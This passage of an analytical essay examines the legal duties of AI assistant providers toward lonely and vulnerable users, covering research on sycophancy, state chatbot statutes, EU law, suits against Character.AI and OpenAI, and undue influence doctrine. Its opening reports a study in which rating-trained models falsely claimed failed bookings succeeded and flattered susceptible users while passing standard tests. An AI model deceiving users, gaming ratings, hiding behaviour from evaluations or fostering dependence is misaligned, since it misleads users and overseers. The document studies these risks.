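The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the training material. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings but made things worse in others. In a flight-booking task, for example, training on ratings had led the model to claim that failed bookings had gone through. With the filter, it more often tried to talk users out of booking. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original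 on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

The experiment's main weakness is that another language model played the users. The researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful replies, so the study shows what training can do if such people exist and leave clues in what they write. It can't show how common such people are. Harmful behavior also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these too are small and old by current standards.

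In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The episode is evidence that training on user approval can make a deployed model more flattering, but it doesn't show that the model flattered susceptible users more than others.

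In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested a newer model, looking for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs or take over their moral judgments or personal decisions. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the assistant's words and regretted it, but users who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly.

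Those ratings would make a bad training signal if a developer used them directly. The team also tested a preference model, which is trained to predict which replies people would prefer and is used to score replies in training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then picked the replies that the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies. So the usual training signal neither encouraged such replies, as Williams and colleagues' simulated ratings had, nor discouraged them.

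Anthropic says that each generation of its models flatters users less than the last, though flattery hasn't disappeared. But Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was a little less warm than the version that produced the most attachment in their trial.

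Flattery can also affect a user's relationships with other people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports experiments in which people who discussed a real conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair the conflict. An assistant that agrees with Ruth about her sister could do similar damage, and she might well rate its response positively.

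### Do vulnerable users fare worse under the same treatment?

To show that vulnerable users need extra protection, researchers have to show that an assistant's design harms them more than it harms other users. If lonely users end up worse off with an engaging design than with a plain one, for example, researchers have to check whether that difference is larger for them than for everyone else. Finding that vulnerable users end up lonelier or more depressed than others isn't enough, because they started out that way.

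Fang and colleagues came closest to testing this, and their results were mixed. The strongest sign of extra harm was that impersonal conversations increased problematic use more than conversations on freely chosen topics did among people who already had more of it. They also found that personal conversations led to less socialising among people who had socialised little to begin with. That second result (p = 0.02) could easily be due to chance, because the team made 16 comparisons, testing two voice modes against text and two kinds of topic against free choice on four outcomes each.

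On the other hand, people who began with high dependence became less dependent with the expressive voice than with text, and less dependent with personal topics than with free choice. Warmth seems to have helped some of the people one might expect it to harm. A provider that made its assistant colder whenever it detected dependence could make things worse.

These findings need some caution. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which describes the same trial, notes that the researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one. By then, the assigned chatbot could already have affected the scores they used to group people. The subgroup differences they highlighted also concern dependence, problematic use and socialising, not how lonely people were at the start.

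The trial found other apparent risk factors. People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others finished lonelier, while older participants and those who had used companion chatbots before finished more dependent. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether the people who finished lonelier would have done so without one.

The pattern is much clearer in real conversations, but the evidence that it is causal is weaker. Sharma and colleagues used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and about 1 in 55 showed moderate vulnerability. The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose with each level of apparent user vulnerability, from none to severe.

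Vulnerable users might simply discuss riskier subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Looking only at conversations with at least moderate potential partly reduces the influence of subject. In those conversations, more vulnerable users more often showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief or taken an action they regretted. These signs were even more strongly linked to attachment to the assistant and to treating it as an authority.

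This is the best available evidence that similar conversations affect vulnerable people more, but the conversations weren't identical. The same model judged both the user's vulnerability and the harm from a single transcript, and people who are open about their distress may also be more open about their regrets. The researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in only 0.048% of conversations, and that they had taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. They think the true rates are higher because many users never come back to report what happened.

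Williams and colleagues' result supports a heightened duty on different grounds. The susceptible users in their study fared worse because the model treated them worse. A provider can't answer this by showing that the average user is fine, but a duty to check how its assistant treats susceptible users would address it directly.

Trials on the general public are also too small to detect the worst outcomes. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At that rate, a trial with 981 people would include one or two such users in a week, too few to confirm or rule out the kind of deaths alleged in lawsuits against providers.

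There is a case for a heightened duty even if vulnerable users are no easier to influence, because the same effect can harm them more. The garage hand in *Paris v Stepney* was no more likely than his colleagues to get a splinter of metal in his eye, but he had only one good eye. If a month of personal conversations with an assistant makes everyone slightly less inclined to confide in other people, someone with a dozen close friends will hardly notice, but Ruth may lose her relationship with her sister.

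## What do current statutes and lawsuits require of providers?

Most chatbot laws give extra protection to two groups, children and people who express suicidal thoughts. A lonely adult who isn't in crisis usually gets little more than a notice that the assistant isn't human. People who sue can also rely on older, more general laws on defective products, negligence and unfair trading, but courts have settled little about how these apply to chatbot conversations.

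### New York and California

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, according to JCOTS, so the states have written most of the American rules. New York acted first. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) covers systems that are designed to simulate a sustained human relationship and that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The bill exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency, and the provider of a general assistant would probably claim that exemption.

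New York's AI companion law requires covered providers to tell users that they aren't talking to a human at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and every three hours while it continues. Providers must also make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer that user to a crisis service. The law took effect on November 5, 2025, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, as Mitrani explains in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

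The New York statute also defines "emotional recognition algorithms" as software that detects emotion in text, voice or video. It uses the term only to describe which products the law covers, so it doesn't require a provider to act when its software detects sadness.

California's first law applies more broadly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, has applied since January 2026 to any system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", even if its provider designed it for something else. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice speakers. In *Adam's Law*, a law-firm analysis, Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that this definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

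SB 243 requires a provider to disclose that its chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for one. To offer the chatbot, the provider must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include a crisis referral when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. From July 2027 providers must report each year how many referrals they made. Injured users can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

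In both states, the duty to refer a user depends on what the user expresses. Suppose Ruth lives in California. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and a regulator might argue that a good method would detect the saved note about her feeling like a burden. The provider could answer that feeling like a burden is not an expression of suicidal thoughts. Even if the provider lost that argument, Ruth would be entitled only to a helpline number, which has little to do with her subscription, her savings or her sister.

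### The state laws of 2026

State legislatures considered about 100 chatbot bills in 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that twelve states had laws aimed at companion chatbots by September. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most require disclosure, a crisis protocol and safeguards for minors, and ban posing as a licensed professional.

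The focus on minors is partly political. A White House executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on children for that reason. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that companies were also trying to have safety rules written to exempt some of their key products.

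Oregon and Washington went further than California's first law. *The Rest of the West*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that Oregon requires "additional intervention" when a user continues to express distress after a referral, a phrase the legislature didn't define. Oregon's protocol also covers an intent to self-harm, which people don't always state, so a provider may have to infer it. This is the closest any of these West Coast laws comes to requiring providers to act on inferred vulnerability in adults, and it still concerns a crisis.

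Washington's law bars assistants from using certain manipulative practices with minors. They may not offer excessive praise, discourage breaks, promote isolation from family or encourage spending tied to the relationship. These rules protect only minors, though they would suit lonely adults just as well. FPF warns that some of the terms are vague. For example, a ban on promoting isolation is hard to apply when the family is abusive, and Ruth's provider would face much the same difficulty over her sister.

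California added a similar list in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Under the text published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a provider that allows children must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from:

- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support;
- flattering a child out of proportion to the context;
- claiming to be capable of emotion; and
- asking for purchases framed as necessary to maintain the relationship.

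The provider must also turn off memory between conversations by default, with some flexibility for users aged 16 and 17, and limit use to two hours a day. If it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant chats for at least three years, which would preserve them as evidence.

Providers can avoid finding out users' ages by applying the child protections to everyone. Ruth would then benefit from all of them, and the assistant's plea that it would miss her might well breach the rule on purchases. But she would also lose the assistant's memory, and her late-night conversations would be cut short, at least until the provider knew that she was an adult. Most providers will probably prefer to check ages, and after that they may flatter an 18-year-old in ways they must try to prevent with a 17-year-old.

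| Law | Starts | What a distressed adult gets | What minors get as well | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Crisis referral; notice every three hours | Nothing more | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Crisis referral; notice if the user could be misled | Break reminders; limits on sexual material (Adam's Law replaces these) | Injured users |
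| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 2027 | Crisis referral, then "additional intervention" | Limits on simulated emotional dependence and on rewards for use | Injured users |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Crisis referral, including for eating disorders; notice every three hours | Hourly notices; bans on isolation, excessive praise and relationship spending | Injured users, through consumer law |
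| California, Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | Nothing more, if the provider determines ages | Limits on memory, flattery, emotional reliance and time | Public prosecutors; harmed children |

### Does European law cover loneliness?

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some exploitation of vulnerable people. The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers all kinds of AI systems, not only companion products.

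Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation" if they materially distort the person's behavior in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It applies even if the system uses none of the manipulative techniques covered by Article 5(1)(a). Under both bans, the distortion can be the system's objective or merely its effect. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

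Loneliness doesn't fit well under the three grounds in Article 5(1)(b). Ruth is 61, but a regulator would have to show that the assistant exploited a weakness due to her age, and younger widows grieve too. Disability is a better fit for some users, because the Act borrows a definition that covers long-term mental impairments that hinder a person's full participation in society. Lasting, severe depression could qualify, but low self-worth or a few months of grief probably would not.

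The European Commission said in guidelines issued in February 2025 that the last ground doesn't cover loneliness, even though being widowed and isolated is a social situation in the ordinary sense. In its view the ground covers lasting circumstances such as extreme poverty, and can cover temporary ones such as unemployment or heavy debt. It excluded loneliness because anyone can be lonely, which is a little odd as a reason, since anyone can lose a job as well. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could take a different view.

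The Commission added that exploiting loneliness could still fall under Article 5(1)(a). That provision might cover Ruth's investment if the assistant deceived her and she lost much of her $30,000. A plea to renew is manipulative, but $240 is probably too little to count as significant harm. The harm involving her sister is serious enough, but if the assistant agreed with Ruth only because its training had rewarded agreement, a regulator might struggle to show a purposefully manipulative technique.

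New consumer legislation might fill part of this gap. In its 2026 work programme, the Commission plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the fourth quarter. Its subjects include manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so providers are unlikely to owe any duties under it for some time.

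China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final version took effect in July 2026. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. It also prohibited providers from designing services to replace social contact.

A rule like that could protect Ruth before she reached a crisis. But to comply, a provider would have to monitor all its users' emotions, and the classifiers that Sehgal and colleagues tested were too weak for that.

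### What the court decided in Garcia

The most important American ruling on an assistant and a vulnerable user came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on the app's characters and that the company had designed the app to foster that dependence.

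In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, allowed most of the case to proceed. The surviving claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair trade practices and unjust enrichment. She dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Because she was deciding whether to dismiss the case before any evidence was heard, she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. She did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death.

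The defective design claim depended on whether the app was a product. Under strict product liability, a maker can be liable for a dangerous defect even if it was careful, but courts have usually refused to apply this rule to ideas, such as bad advice in a book. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the lack of a proper age check, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

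That distinction is harder to apply to the assistant's agreement that Ruth's sister would be better off without Ruth's calls. The agreement is an idea expressed in words, but Ruth's lawyer could argue that the training that made the assistant agreeable, or the memory that kept bringing up her low opinion of herself, was a design defect. Another judge might reasonably see this as an indirect attempt to punish the words. Product liability would also help little with the renewal or the investment, because it mainly compensates injury to people and property and seldom covers purely financial loss.

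Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbot wrote. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. If courts later decide that it is, a law or judgment that penalises a company because its chatbot agreed with a user would probably face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling public interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Laws about age checks, cancellation buttons or undisclosed commissions would be easier to defend, because they don't depend on the opinion the chatbot expressed.

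Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case in October, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Conway's order can persuade other judges, but it doesn't bind them because it came from a trial court.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It blamed high costs and mentioned possible liabilities from litigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which quotes the court papers. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it hoped to find a buyer that would keep the platform running but would otherwise wind it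 down.

Bankruptcy creates two problems for protecting vulnerable users through lawsuits. A user who wins may have to share the company's remaining money with its other creditors. If the platform closes, users attached to its characters will lose them, as some Replika users lost a relationship when Luka changed its product.

### The suits against OpenAI

In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed the first prominent death claim against OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his dependence, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. Seven more suits followed that November. Four concerned deaths, three of them of adults, and JCOTS then counted five wrongful death suits against the company. The complaints present only the plaintiffs' allegations.

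OpenAI denied in its November 2025 answer to the Raine suit that ChatGPT had caused the death. It made several arguments:

- **Earlier risk.** Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT.
- **Referrals.** ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.
- **Misuse.** He had broken the terms of use, which require parental consent for minors and forbid users to get around safeguards.
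- **Immunity.** The company also relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide.

Evidence that a user was already suicidal could help either side. It makes it harder to prove that the assistant caused his death, but if the provider could tell that he was suicidal, it had more reason to take care, like the employer in *Paris v Stepney*. The referrals could also hurt OpenAI's case, because more than 100 of them would show that the system often detected the danger, and a jury might ask why the conversation continued in the same way afterward. Section 230 was written for material posted by other people, and it is doubtful that it covers replies generated by a company's own model.

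State governments have relied mainly on consumer law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that they promoted ChatGPT in a way that leads ordinary consumers to believe it has clinical expertise. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in October, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and appears compassionate while "preying on the vulnerable".

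A state suing under these laws can usually challenge a deceptive practice without proving that it caused a particular person's death, which avoids the hardest issue in the Raine case. It still has to show that the practice is unfair or deceptive. The deception is clear if ChatGPT presents itself as a doctor, but a state would need a broader argument about unfairness if ChatGPT is simply too agreeable with a lonely woman.

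OpenAI replied to the eight states in public statements, saying that ChatGPT has protections for teenagers, reminds people to take breaks during long use and is reviewed with the help of outside experts. It added that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures describe typical use, so they are no answer to an allegation about the small number of users in danger. An average can hide how those users are treated, as it did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

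### A duty to warn

Some lawyers would go further and require a provider to act when it learns that a user is dangerous. Their model is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case about a patient who told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that when a therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person.

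The law professor Anat Lior argues in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026) that courts could extend this duty to AI companies. One of her examples is a user whose ChatGPT account OpenAI suspended in June 2025. OpenAI staff considered alerting the authorities but decided that the conversations did not meet the company's threshold of immediate risk. In February 2026, the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

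Lior would also consider including danger to the user. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot formed a romantic relationship with his son and encouraged his suicide. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. Lior suggests that a provider in that position might have to limit access, contact the authorities or alert an emergency contact the user had named.

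She argues that the duty arises because a company that has flagged and reviewed a conversation knows something that perhaps nobody else knows. She adds that therapists have to break a strong duty of confidentiality to give a warning, whereas technology companies owe a much weaker one. Such a negligence claim would also avoid the dispute over whether software is a product.

The main objection is that violence and suicide are hard to predict, even for trained clinicians. Lior accepts that false alarms would be common with so many users. If every flag led to a call to the police, some of the mistaken visits could do harm.

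A broad duty could also reduce users' privacy by leading companies to read more conversations and hand sensitive information to governments. It might discourage people from seeking help, since some who now confide only in an assistant would presumably stop if they thought the provider might phone a relative. Lior counts weak confidentiality in favour of a duty, but these risks could make it a reason to strengthen confidentiality first.

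Companies might instead stop monitoring, since the duty would apply only to what they know. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness and proposes limiting the duty to conversations that automated systems flag. Human review, as in the OpenAI case, would remove some false alarms. This narrower duty is easier to defend, particularly for repeated flags and explicit threats. It still wouldn't help Ruth, who hasn't threatened anyone and whose main risk is gradually losing contact with other people.

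Virginia considered a similar duty in SB 796. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the bill would have required reasonable efforts to notify emergency services or the police in some high-risk cases, and it raised significant concerns about privacy and safety. The legislature didn't enact it and sent it to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science for study.

### Adults who are lonely but not in crisis

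Ruth's three incidents mostly fall outside the new chatbot laws. If she were 17, Adam's Law would restrict the plea for renewal, and Washington's law would restrict advice that promoted isolation from her family. She is 61, so neither protection applies once the provider has established her age. The crisis protocols don't apply to her unless she expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The main duties in the New York and California laws wouldn't stop the provider from taking a $600 commission on an investment its assistant recommended, though another law might.

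One of the Virginia bills that JCOTS studied would have come much closer by requiring providers to identify when any user was becoming emotionally dependent and take steps to reduce the risk. This heightened duty would have been based on inferred vulnerability and applied to users of any age, whether or not they were in crisis. To comply, providers would have needed a detector of a kind that nobody has shown to work well on ordinary conversations, although dependence may be easier to spot than loneliness because a provider can see how often someone returns.

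JCOTS recommends several protections that don't require providers to infer anything about a user. Providers would have to let all users leave a chat or delete an account without manipulative obstacles, and offer a default model with limited flattery. The first rule would address Ruth's renewal if lawmakers extended it to cancelling a subscription. The second might have made the assistant less likely to agree with her about her sister, but it could still have missed why that conversation mattered so much to her.

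SB 243 expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so someone like Ruth in California could also turn to the much older law of undue influence. California's statutory definition of undue influence lists emotional distress and isolation as evidence of vulnerability.

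## When does the law presume undue influence?

A court can undo a transaction if one party's influence displaced the other's independent judgment. Normally the person who complains has to prove this. But if she shows that she trusted or depended on the other party, and that ordinary motives don't explain the transaction, the court will infer undue influence unless the other party produces evidence against it. This presumption could help Ruth undo her $30,000 investment. It probably wouldn't apply to the $240 renewal, and the doctrine hardly covers the advice about her sister.

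### Actual and presumed influence

Lawyers call undue influence "actual" when the claimant proves directly what the other party did, such as threatening her or pressing her until she gave in. They call it "presumed" when she asks the court to infer it from the relationship and the transaction. The leading account of both is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided eight appeals. In each, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his business.

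Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, explained that a person may agree to whatever someone she trusts proposes, so he can abuse her trust without overt persuasion. An assistant could influence Ruth the same way. Four months of warm replies might incline her to follow its suggestions, even if a judge reading the logs would find no single message that looked like pressure.

The claimant doesn't strictly have to show that the transaction hurt her. If Ruth had direct proof of improper pressure, she could have the investment set aside even if it was doing well. She could also argue both kinds of influence at once. Ho (2002) notes in *Undue Influence* that several judges in *Etridge* doubted the value of the labels, because people exert influence in too many ways to classify.

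### How the presumption works

A claimant starts by proving that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that the other party gained ascendancy over her. For a few relationships, including parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, the law presumes the influence and allows no evidence to the contrary.

Courts seem unlikely to add assistants to that list. In *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), the High Court of Australia refused to presume influence between engaged couples because people now get engaged in such varied circumstances. Users' trust in assistants also varies a lot. According to Autonomy's British report *Me Myself and AI* (2025), only one in four young people trust their AI companion "completely" or "quite a bit".

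Ruth would therefore need evidence about her own case. The House of Lords asked whether one party had placed enough trust in the other, whatever their relationship. Dependence or vulnerability could also be enough. A bank's customer won't normally meet this test, but may in exceptional cases.

Four months of nightly conversation is good evidence that Ruth trusts the assistant with her feelings, but weaker evidence that she trusts it with her savings. The difference matters because Lord Nicholls described the presumption mainly in terms of trusting someone with one's financial affairs. Her case would be stronger if she had also asked the assistant about bills and pensions and followed its suggestions.

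She must then show that the transaction calls for explanation. The test comes from a Victorian case, *Allcard v Skinner*, in which Lord Justice Lindley asked whether a gift was too large to be explained by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives. Lord Nicholls thought the law would look ridiculous without this limit, because courts would have to treat every child's Christmas present to a parent and every patient's agreement to pay a doctor's reasonable fees as suspect. Even a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts doesn't ordinarily call for explanation, because she usually has a stake in the business, whereas Ruth has no such stake in her provider's revenue.

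Ho objects that "calls for explanation" merely restates the conclusion. A judge still has to compare how badly the claimant did with what the relationship would explain, and two judges could easily disagree about Ruth's case. Nobody would find it odd if she had $600,000 in savings and put $30,000 into an ordinary index fund. But the provider would have to explain the sale if the $30,000 was nearly everything she had and the product locked it up for ten years.

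Once Ruth has proved both facts, the provider must produce evidence that she decided freely. The overall burden of proof stays with her, and the judge weighs all the evidence at the end of the trial. But a provider that offers no evidence will normally lose. In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), an impoverished father persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance for his debts. He didn't appear in court to explain himself, so the children won. The worse the transaction is for the weaker party, the more convincing the explanation has to be.

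### What independent advice can do

A provider can't rebut the presumption just by showing that Ruth understood the investment and wanted it. The Court of Appeal's *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002) concerned Dennis Pritler, who was in a rather similar position. He was a retired teacher of 72 who lived alone and was losing his mobility. A neighbour found him holding onto railings in distress, took him home, and began shopping for him and keeping him company. The next year he gave her £297,005, almost 92% of his liquid assets.

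The trial judge found that the gift was Pritler's own idea and that the neighbour had never pressed him, but the Court of Appeal set the gift aside. The neighbour had not shown that he gave the money after "full, free and informed thought", because nobody had told him the total, what share of his wealth it was, or that cashing in his investments would leave him with a tax bill of nearly £50,000. Lord Justice Ward added that the problem in such cases is a lack of independence, and that a person can lack independence while fully understanding what he is doing. So it would not be enough for Ruth's provider to show that she was the one who raised the subject of investing, or that she ticked a box.

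The usual way to rebut the presumption is to show that a qualified outsider explained the transaction to the claimant before she agreed. Such advice isn't required, and it isn't always enough. Lord Nicholls held that whether the advice actually freed the claimant from the other party's influence was a question of fact. The wives' lawyers in *Etridge* had argued that solicitors' advice was often so perfunctory that the whole system was a charade.

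*Thorne v Kennedy* shows that good legal advice does not always stop someone from signing a bad agreement. Ms Thorne, who was 36 and had no substantial assets, moved to Australia to marry a 67-year-old property developer worth at least $18 million. About eleven days before the wedding, he told her that it would not go ahead unless she signed an agreement. The agreement gave her nothing if they separated within three years, and $50,000 if they separated later without children. Her solicitor urged her not to sign, and Ms Thorne understood her to mean that the agreement was the worst the solicitor had ever seen. Ms Thorne signed it anyway, and after the wedding she signed a second version against the same advice.

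Five of the seven judges found undue influence. They reasoned that her decision to sign despite such emphatic advice could itself suggest that she wasn't deciding freely. *Reconsidering Independent Advice* (Maher and Puttick, 2020) points out that lawyers had generally regarded independent advice as an answer to many such claims, and *Thorne* apparently changes this.

An assistant's standard reminder to consult a professional would therefore carry little weight. Reassurance from a second model run by the same provider would carry even less, because that model isn't independent. Ruth would need to talk to an adviser who knew about the commission, and then have time to think. Even that might not help if she then told the assistant what the adviser had said and let it change her mind.

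Advice of this kind is reasonable for a $30,000 investment, but it could cost more than a $240 subscription. Requiring such advice for every purchase would mostly make small purchases impractical for lonely people.

### Pressure that leaves no practical choice

Without the marriage, Ms Thorne would have had no job, visa, home or community in Australia, and her family had already flown in for the wedding. The majority of the High Court of Australia held that pressure can amount to undue influence without being improper. They asked how far the pressure had constrained her in weighing the alternatives and choosing between them. Her capacity for judgment had to be markedly below normal because of the other person's influence, but she didn't have to be an automaton.

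Few users depend on an assistant for a home or a visa, but a provider can control something a user dreads losing. Suppose Ruth's provider had told her it would erase four months of shared memory at midnight unless she bought the annual plan. That would resemble the developer's ultimatum, with lower stakes. If the assistant only told her it would miss her, she would still be free to close the app.

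American courts have looked more closely at the methods of persuasion. The classic example is the California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, had just been arrested and questioned on charges of homosexual activity and hadn't slept for 40 hours. According to his complaint, the school superintendent and his principal came to his apartment and said they were there to help. They told him that there was no time to consult a lawyer, and that the district would fire him and publicise the arrest unless he resigned at once. He signed, and when the charges were dismissed a month later, he tried to get his job back.

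The court held that these allegations, if true, could justify undoing the resignation. It described undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment", and accepted that emotional anguish could make someone susceptible to it. Odorizzi didn't need to show a relationship of trust, which the presumption would have required. The court listed seven signs that often accompany excessive persuasion, and most have a counterpart in the design of an assistant.

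| Sign of overpersuasion | How it might appear with an assistant |
|---|---|
| An unusual or inappropriate time | A renewal offer in the middle of a conversation about a bereavement |
| An unusual place | Little help, since users normally both chat and shop on their phones |
| Insistence on finishing at once | A discount with a countdown |
| Extreme emphasis on the consequences of delay | A warning that the companion or its memories will disappear |
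| Several persuaders against one person | Several characters, or one assistant backed up by notifications and emails |
| No adviser on the weaker side | A user alone with the assistant, which is nearly always the case |
| Claims that there is no time to consult anyone | An offer that expires before the user could reach an adviser |

A court shouldn't just count these signs. Ruth always talks to the assistant at night and alone, so neither fact reveals much about what the provider did. Evidence that the provider chose the moment would matter more. The court in *Odorizzi* cited *Moore v. Moore*, in which a murdered man's relatives persuaded his pregnant widow to sign away her share of his estate a day or two after the funeral. The judges inferred that the relatives had picked a time when she was least able to resist. An assistant with a note about Ruth's grief could time a sales offer just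 as well, and the provider's records might show whether such offers tended to follow sad conversations.

Ordinary salesmanship remains lawful. The court gave the example of a woman who buys a dress on impulse because the saleswoman used all her wiles. If her best friend then dislikes the dress, she still can't return it.

### California's four factors

California later wrote a fuller definition into section 15610.70 of its Welfare and Institutions Code. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, undue influence is excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will, causes them "to act or refrain from acting", and results in inequity. The section is part of a law that protects dependent adults and people aged 65 or over, so Ruth, at 61, would probably have to rely on the older definition that Odorizzi used. That definition covers taking unfair advantage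 of another person's weakness of mind, or a grossly oppressive advantage of their distress. The newer section is still a useful checklist, because a court applying it must consider four factors.

The first factor is the victim's vulnerability. Evidence of it includes emotional distress, isolation, dependency, and whether the influencer knew or should have known about the vulnerability. The saved note about Ruth's loneliness would be evidence of her isolation and of what the provider's system had recorded.

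Courts also look at the influencer's apparent authority, for example as an expert, a health professional or a spiritual adviser. An assistant that compares investments in a confident tone may seem authoritative to Ruth, especially if it has been right about her prescriptions and her tax return.

The tactics listed in the section include "use of affection", haste, secrecy, and control over the victim's contact with other people or access to information. Affection is part of the product with a companion chatbot, so a court would have to consider when and why the assistant used it. Knox and colleagues suggest that companions may influence users' behavior more by adapting to their personalities. AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026) reports 276 dark patterns, or manipulative design features, in five of the most popular companion apps. It concludes that the apps probably use these patterns,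 along with human-like features and erotic content, to increase engagement, encourage personal disclosures and promote paid features.

The last factor is the fairness of the result. A judge compares what the victim gave with what she received, and with what she had previously intended. Ruth had decided to cancel, so renewing went against her plans, but $20 a month is probably a fair price for a service she uses every night. The investment would look much worse if she had always kept her money in a savings account. An unfair result doesn't by itself prove undue influence.

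### Can a system without intentions exert undue influence?

In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, Paterson and Bant (2026) point out that courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans. An AI system isn't sentient, and it pursues purposes that humans have defined. If undue influence requires deliberately taking advantage of someone, a provider could argue that neither its software nor its staff did so.

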